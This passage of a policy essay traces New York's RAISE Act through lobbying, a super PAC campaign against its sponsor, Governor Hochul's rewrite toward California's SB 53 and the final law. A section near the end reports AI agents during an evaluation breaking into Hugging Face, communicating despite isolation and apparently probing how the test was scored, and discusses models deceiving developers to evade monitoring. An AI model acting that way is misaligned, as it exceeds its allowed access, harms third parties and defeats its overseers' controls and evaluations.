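The poll is decent evidence that New Yorkers liked the general idea, but it cannot show that they had weighed the bill. The interviews took place before print B existed. Shelter also reported that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill, but Mowshowitz's caveat is a good reason to doubt that number.

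### From a memo to a super PAC

Mowshowitz wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had tried to kill the bill before the vote by circulating a memo and reportedly calling members. City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) attributed the memo to the American Innovators Network, which the firm backs. The memo attacked three New York AI bills together and warned that teachers and domestic violence services could face legal trouble for using AI, but RAISE placed no duties on people who only used AI. Bores responded by attacking the firm over an unrelated hire.

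The network then paid for a public campaign. Transformer found more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts and more than $100,000 in digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the network's ads about RAISE more than six million times.

A much richer group, Leading the Future, soon joined in. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported another $25 million from the firm's two founders.

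On 17 November 2025 the super PAC made Bores its first target, as The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, noted with approval. The super PAC's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) wrote that the super PAC soon raised its pledge from "millions" to at least $10 million.

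The super PAC's first ads attacked the bill itself, claiming that RAISE would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) recounts that the group changed the subject six weeks later, as Bores had expected. Other ads attacked his former job at Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders was among the super PAC's donors. Mowshowitz followed the race in his newsletter, and the "Alex Bores Watch" section of *AI #161 Part 2* covers Bores' interview with Vanity Fair.

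### The June 2026 primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and finished about 5,000 votes ahead, according to The Information. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, while groups favoring AI safety rules had spent $19 million for him. Anthropic backed one of those groups, Public First Action, a year after Clark had criticized the bill. Lasher had $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

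Each side interpreted the result in its own favor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC made him famous. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) had argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks were helping him. In comments that Encode AI reproduced, Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, accused Bores's supporters of trying to spin an embarrassing loss.

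The result is weak evidence about what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored it and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress, so a voter who disliked the bill gained little by choosing him over Bores. Many voters were probably thinking about other issues. Rogelberg cited a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

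## The governor's rewrite and what became of the provisions he supported

Leading the Future's first ads against Bores ran the same week that Governor Hochul took up his bill. On 9 December 2025, according to Axios, she sent the legislature a copy with the whole text crossed out. The replacement text was almost identical to California's SB 53.

Two people who had seen the markup gave Lapowsky the news for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, and one of them summed up the governor's position as "Take it or leave it." Lapowsky gave Hochul's deadline as 20 December, which fits the ten-day period for a legislature still formally in session, not the thirty-day one. The sponsors therefore had less than two weeks to negotiate over a text they had spent more than a year writing.

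### What SB 53 does, and what the proposal left out

SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The maximum fine is $1 million.

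By adopting that wording, Hochul would have removed most of what made the June text stricter:

- the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- the duty to report events that show a higher risk of disaster but have not yet hurt anyone
- the rule on knowledge distillation
- coverage based on spending on computing, not on revenue
- fines of up to 10 and 30 million dollars

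One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The large labs already had to obey SB 53 in California, so a copy of it in New York would mostly have let a second attorney general punish violations. That has some value if California enforces its law weakly, but it is a small gain for a year of work.

Another source complained about the loss of the distillation rule, saying, "They just let China off the hook." The sponsors had included the rule partly with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. The complaint overstates what the June text would have done, since that text imposed no duties on most distillers and DeepSeek could have stayed exempt under either version.

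### Why she wanted the change

Nobody outside the governor's office knows how much the lobbying mattered. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. That fits the timing of the ads against Bores, which began months before his primary but only days before her deadline. The American Prospect's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul Caves to Big Tech on AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported that technology interests had held fundraisers for Hochul before the rewrite. But Bores had held one for her too, which raised $250,000. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations did not affect the governor's decisions.

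A less dramatic explanation is that Newsom had signed SB 53 and the industry could accept it. Companies had been urging Hochul to bring RAISE closer to the California law, Axios reported, and some people in Washington had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. In October, Transformer had predicted that the release ban and the broader coverage were at risk.

Governor Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the trade group for New York's technology companies, had asked. The group had told lawmakers that it preferred some of RAISE's language to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources, but Hochul's proposal dropped that language.

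### What the sponsors won back

Hochul and the legislators were deadlocked at first, with Hochul treating her proposal as her best offer. The legislators then gave up their own text and negotiated changes to California's. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what they obtained.

The largest gain was on reporting. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in the June text, and that period can start when a company reasonably believes that one has occurred. Hochul's first proposal would have given them 15 days and counted only definite incidents. The reasonable-belief standard matters because a company that has to report only what it has formally determined can delay its report by putting off the determination. Hochul's signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced, mentions only the determination.

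The sponsors also changed some of the language about safety plans. A developer has to explain how it will "handle" various risks, while California's law requires it to explain how it will "approach" them, and it has to describe its measures in "detail". The edits are small, but both laws let companies choose their own precautions, so much depends on how specific a plan has to be. A lab can describe an approach to bioweapon risk in one paragraph without committing to any particular test.

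The sponsors also got a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises cybersecurity at the state's financial firms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the office can write rules and consider requiring further reports or publications.

The sponsors failed to save the release ban or the test based on computing costs. They ended up with fines of one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine noted reports that Hochul had wanted a flat one million.

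Two smaller provisions respond to complaints from the bill's opponents. If an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer can explain the limits of what it knows in its incident report. That should help companies that release open models, since they often cannot see how others use them. A large developer can also argue in court that someone else caused the harm, which responds to the fear that labs would have to pay for any harm criminals did with their products.

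Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her memorandum she described the replacement of nearly the entire text as "certain clarifications". Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". The deal does go beyond SB 53 on reporting speed, repeat fines and oversight, but it is much weaker than the bill he had passed in June. The amending bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, put the deal into law in the 2026 session.

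### The three texts compared

The last column of the table shows what happened to each feature of the bill that Mowshowitz had read.

| Feature | June text | SB 53 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more detail than SB 53 | Survived |
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Survived in a different form |
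| Harm threshold | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Grew |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | Went |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Survived, for fewer kinds of event |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Cut by nine tenths |
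| Oversight office | None | Existing emergency services office | New office with power to make rules | Grew |

Mowshowitz expected most of the benefit to come from published plans, which the final law still requires. He also liked the bill's narrow scope, and the final law still applies to only a few companies, though not quite the same ones. Under the June text, a well-funded lab with little revenue would have had duties once it had trained a large enough model. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The final law exempts such a company from the main duties until its annual revenue passes $500 million, which is odd for a safety law because higher revenue does not make a company's model more dangerous.

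The new definition does fix one flaw. The final law has no cost test, so falling computing prices no longer let larger models escape.

The loss of the release ban is more serious. City & State reported that the agreed language only requires a developer to give a warning in its safety plan. Mowshowitz had treated the ban as too obvious to need defending, but it was the only clause that could have stopped a company from releasing a model after its own tests went badly.

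The new fines are also small for companies of this size. A firm with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. Like the June fines, the new fines do not increase with the amount of damage.

SB 53 also includes whistleblower protections, which the New York sponsors had dropped from their bill in June. Most of the affected labs are based in California, so many of their employees can rely on SB 53 whatever New York does.

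### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of how much the reporting duty shrank. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Neither New York text was in force at the time, so no regulator has ruled on whether the attack had to be reported. The answers below are based only on the wording of the two texts and assume that the models were large enough to count as frontier models.

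Under the June text, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report. The isolation failure looks like a "critical failure" of technical controls, one of the four listed kinds of event. The event also had to give evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, which included very costly crimes committed by an AI model acting on its own. Breaking into another company's computers would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. Because these agents had attacked a real company, it would be hard to accept an argument from OpenAI that behavior in a test is poor evidence about ordinary use.

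The final law takes its list of critical safety incidents from SB 53. Three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

Nobody has reported that the break-in injured anyone or did damage on a catastrophic scale.

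The fourth kind is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count. A hacking evaluation is not obviously such a test, so the exception might not have protected OpenAI. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived anyone. OpenAI might have had to report if they hid their messages from it, but probably not if they only used a channel that nobody had closed.

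Lapowsky's article described the California wording as requiring disclosure only after harm has occurred. That is right about most cases, though the rule on deception is an exception. Mowshowitz had wanted companies to write down the events that made them "more worried about risk". The final law lets them keep many of those events to themselves, unless the new office uses its rulemaking power to ask for more disclosure.

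### Trump's executive order

Two days after Hochul sent back her markup, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directs federal agencies to challenge laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" and threatens to withhold some federal funds from states that keep such laws. It also directs White House advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*.

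In *AI #146*, on 11 December, Mowshowitz described the promised national rulebook as "a blank sheet of paper" and wrote that his legal sources considered the constitutional challenges extremely weak. A week later, in *AI #147*, he wrote of the order, "Mostly I expect it to quietly do nothing," but added that it would be "quite bad" if the administration managed to use the money to bully the states.

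Hochul signed RAISE the day after that second post. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

The order did not repeal RAISE, since that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine expected federal lawyers to argue that disclosure rules force companies to speak against their will, or that New York was in effect regulating the whole country. The rewrite probably helps the state answer the second argument, because complaints about 50 conflicting regimes are weaker when New York has copied most of its law from California. The first argument would threaten both states' laws equally, because publication requirements are central to both.

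### Mowshowitz's reaction and the forecasts he quoted

Mowshowitz did not comment on Hochul's proposal in *AI #146*, which appeared two days after she made it. After the signing, he wrote in his Christmas-week newsletter that it was "nice" that New York now had its own version of SB 53. He said the final text was "not what we were hoping it would be" but was still "helpful on the margin". His opinion of the bill had fallen since June, when he called it "an important improvement upon the status quo".

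The forecasts Mowshowitz relayed in June were more accurate about whether there would be a law than about what it would contain. They included o3-pro's estimates of a 65% chance that the bill would become law as passed and a 15% chance that it would become law with amendments. The combined 80% was closer to the outcome than Manifold's 57%.

But o3-pro's forecast gave an unamended law more than four times the probability of an amended one. Equal odds on the three possible outcomes (the bill as passed, an amended law or no law) would have put 33% on an amended law, which is what happened, compared with o3-pro's 15%. Even the 15% slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, since it presumably covered minor repairs as well as a complete replacement.

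### Preparing for 2027

Frazier had doubted that New York had the staff to judge a frontier lab's safety work, and the June text gave him little reason to change his mind. The new office partly addresses that concern. Fees on the large developers will help pay for it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it will not depend entirely on the state's general budget. The office also fits the bargain Mowshowitz had accepted in June, since it gives the state a place to build expertise. It is still unclear whether the office can hire people who understand frontier models.

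The duties on developers begin on 1 January 2027.
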